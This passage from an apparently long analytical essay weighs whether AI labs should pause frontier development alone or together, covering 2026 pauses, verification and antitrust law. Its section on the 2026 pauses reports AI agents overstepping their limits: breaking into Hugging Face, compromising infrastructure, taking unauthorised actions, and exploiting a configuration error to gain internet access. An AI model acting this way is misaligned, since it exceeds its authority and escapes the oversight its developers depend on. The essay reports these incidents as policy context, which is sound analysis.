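One reply is that a laboratory can influence others without leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he has long wanted Anthropic to set an example. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few have done so, he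 says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz points out that this also works for a laboratory in second place. It probably wouldn't work for one far behind, because a company with outdated models would lose recruits as well as customers.

Another reply, from a forum discussion of Anthropic's June statement, is that it may not matter who leads. If AI systems can solve the safety problem themselves, any leader will use them to do it, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If the problem is much harder, every developer will fail. This reply leaves out the cases in between, where a developer could solve the problem only by spending a lot of time and money. Anthropic's argument is strongest in those cases, and nobody knows how likely they are.

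### Followers that need the leader's models

The essay *America First* (August 2026) starts from the same tension as Treasury Secretary Bessent's remarks about China. People fear that China would overtake a slower United States, yet say that Chinese laboratories progress by copying American models. If copying explains most of that progress, slowing the development of American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, without a treaty.

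*America First* is about American laboratories as a group. A single company would achieve much less in this way, because distillers could turn to its competitors' models. The essay acknowledges that Chinese engineers have invented methods that American laboratories now use, and it calls the whole idea speculation.

The author would like someone to measure what proportion of each release from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American models. Such a figure would be useful for showing how a developer reached its present level, but it would not be the same as σ, which describes how fast the developer could go on from there. A model might have learned most of its programming skill from Claude's answers, and its developer might still be able to improve it through reinforcement learning after Claude stopped improving.

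*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to progress internally, which would preserve their lead over China. This might slow distillers, but it would not reduce the danger that AI research inside the companies will become automated and accelerate beyond anyone's control, which many of the laboratories' own staff fear.

### Research that needs a champion

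Another argument for slowing alone is that few people pursue a new approach before it has succeeded. A forum commenter guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, very advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. The commenter saw no strong evidence that anyone else was pursuing such AI as effectively, and cited OpenAI's o1, whose approach rivals adopted in earnest only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. On this view, persuading even one of the three to stop is valuable, mainly as a step towards stopping all three.

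The worked model shows how much other developers would have to depend on the three companies for this guess to be right. Suppose some level of capability is three years away at the present pace, and the best developers outside the three companies are six months behind. For the stop to delay that level by five years, those developers would have to lose 60 per cent of their speed once they had caught up, and a ten-year delay would require a loss of 76 per cent. Nobody has measured a loss that high, though the scenario that Gan used implied 81 per cent at first.

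History gives the argument some support. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. She adds that researchers in many countries have barely pursued human cloning, though no agreement between those countries prevents it. She concludes that the economic forces behind a technology are weaker than people commonly think. She also thinks people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

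However, penicillin still needed someone to try it, whereas companies have already spent enormous sums on language models. xAI and Meta, which have both built models at or near the frontier, already know that scaling up works. If the next large advance comes mainly from bigger versions of current models, they know what to build. The argument is stronger for unproven methods, which could take years longer to develop without the few laboratories willing to risk the compute.

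### What a costly pause might change

A forum essay from June 2026 imagined Anthropic stopping all work on capabilities for three months and putting its resources into safety instead. Anthropic would let outsiders check that it had stopped, warn that someone might soon create an uncontrollable AI by accident, and ask its rivals to join it. The writer expected this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their leaders had said they would stop if the others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might carry on, but the writer thought three months was too short for them to catch up much.

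The essay's main evidence was the reaction to Claude Mythos. After Anthropic withheld the model, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal office for information security, called for a German AI safety institute. The writer thought the decision to withhold Mythos contributed more to the reaction than the model's hacking abilities did. The two causes are hard to separate, since governments learned of both at once, and a model that could find flaws in widely used software would have alarmed them anyway.

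Others who favour a unilateral pause expect the sacrifice to make a company's warnings about AI believable, since people often ask companies that give such warnings why they are building it. These supporters cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers. Their warnings probably had almost no direct effect on research, but supporters of this view say they made other researchers and governments take the subject much more seriously.

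Sceptics reply that Anthropic could do this only once and could not undo it. If the others kept going, it would have given up its lead for nothing, and the sceptics think a global pause would be very unlikely to follow. They also think a pause would probably hurt the business. Supporters of a pause point out that Anthropic seemed to gain more than it lost when it refused to let the US military use Claude for any legal purpose. But customers who admired that refusal could keep using the same product, whereas a company that stops improving its models eventually has a worse product to sell.

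A government could make the same gesture with less risk to any one company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The pause could therefore be reversed, which answers part of the sceptics' objection.

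The audience also has to believe that a call for a pause is sincere. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June statement. Chinese readers who suspect that the call is marketing will not treat it as a concession.

These political arguments hardly depend on σ, because rivals could rely heavily on Anthropic's models and still feel no pressure to follow its example.

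### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

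Six days after that restart, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The runs that OpenAI had held back longest were for later versions of Astra, so the full effect of the pause would appear only in those versions.

Anthropic had its own incidents that summer, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

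OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

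On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

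| When | What the developer stopped | How it ended | What other developers did at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer | Largest run restarted on 28 August | Anthropic paused some training; Alibaba and Zhipu published new open models in August |
| Summer | Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Lasted several weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
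| 20 September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without internet access | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pre-training due to start in January, or later if security work falls short | Google released the last of those Gemini models on 18 November |

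The dates of Google's releases come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also quotes a critic complaining that Google was not slowing down while Amodei asked the government to act. Anthropic kept selling new models too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

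### Why these pauses are a weak test

The pauses were too short for their effects to show up in any existing measurement. At the frontier's recent pace, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and six weeks is about 1.7, both well within the margin of error for a single model. If a rival lost 30 per cent of its speed during a six-week stop, it would end up half a point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases.

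The pauses were also partial. OpenAI has acknowledged that its summer pause "did not halt all research", and its staff restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly. Anthropic's November delay covers only pre-training. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

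Some of the accompanying measures may slow the companies for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, the company will have fewer people working on capabilities long after January. Rivals could gain on both companies unless they adopted the same safeguards and diverted similar resources to them.

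OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer because their own agents had attacked real systems. The timing of the pauses does not show that one company followed the other's example, because each would probably have tightened its security even if the other had done nothing. The November delay is a better test of whether companies follow each other because no such attack prompted it, but it is still under way, and the model it affects will not be ready until well into 2027.

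Release dates are a poor guide to how rivals responded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training in September, so it must have trained the model well before the pause. Google's Gemini 4 models also came from earlier work. A rival that decided to speed up or slow down because of a pause would first change its hiring, chip orders and training schedule, most of which outsiders can't see.

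Outsiders often can't see the pauses either. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see when it begins. It does believe that something changed, because on 26 October Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

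The pauses are hardly a better test of the political argument, which concerns a pause that plainly costs the company a great deal. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news, though index funds also had to buy them that day. OpenAI said that its security work had caused "great cost and delays", but the only cost that outsiders have estimated is modest. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is at most 1.5 per cent of a billion-dollar training run, but it leaves out the research that OpenAI could not do in the meantime.

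Anthropic's rivals have so far responded mostly with statements. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, describes statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supporting shared limits or regulation around the time of Amodei's announcement, none of which included a matching delay. It also reports that the United States had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slower pace, though that is a short time for a legislature.

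Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic lost more of its lead by withholding a finished model than it seems to have lost through any of the pauses in training. But this is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't show how fast rivals would have moved if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

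### Slowing down together

Most industry proposals now involve several companies slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

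Critics quickly accused the signatories of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would favour large companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists another complaint, that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, agree that the companies could slow down at any time, but describe pressures not to, including competition, planned share sales and a White House that wants to stay ahead of China.

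Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by carrying on even if all the others stopped, so only a penalty could hold an agreement together. Anthropic claims its preferences are different, and expects that it would stop if the others verifiably stopped. If the other companies share that preference, each mainly needs to be sure that the rest have stopped, and reliable inspection could achieve much of what a penalty would. Inspection alone will not be enough if even one company would rather race.

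Inspection is difficult, however. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. It adds that a company that continued in secret could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments took decades to build comparable systems for nuclear weapons.

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each laboratory, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Evaluators with an ordinary employee's access could see whether a company had stopped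 a training run. But Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not given them all the access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The fear of spillovers therefore makes a pause harder to check.

In his November essay Amodei asked Congress to go further. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and government authority to block training or releases. He also wants laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would give people time to study the model before it speeds up research. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Unless the law also covered customers, a developer that released its model during the wait would let rivals use it for their own research first.

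OpenAI's leaders, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit the same day. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies that build many small custom models cannot. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would avoid much of that problem, but would not cover smaller open models that anyone can modify.

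Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time the world needs. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. In the worked model, a delay of many years would therefore need China's cooperation unless Chinese developers depend almost entirely on American ones.

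### Whether laboratories may lawfully agree to pause

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American companies could break antitrust law by agreeing with each other to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, such as deals between competitors to limit output. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

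The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. All resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme.

| Version | How a pause happens | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
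|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Formal agreement | The laboratories commit themselves to each other | High, and a court might condemn it outright |

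OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have decided on their 2026 pauses alone, so those pauses carry little antitrust risk. Anthropic's June statement is riskier, because the company publicly offered to stop if competitors did. If a rival accepted the offer, that might begin to form an agreement. The provisions that would make such an agreement work, such as duties to notify each other and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

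Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue whatever the federal government's view, so a sympathetic White House could not fully protect the companies.

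The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty with new guidance on when courts should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect safety work. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. The law would also cover American companies that refused to join an agreement, but not foreign developers outside US jurisdiction.
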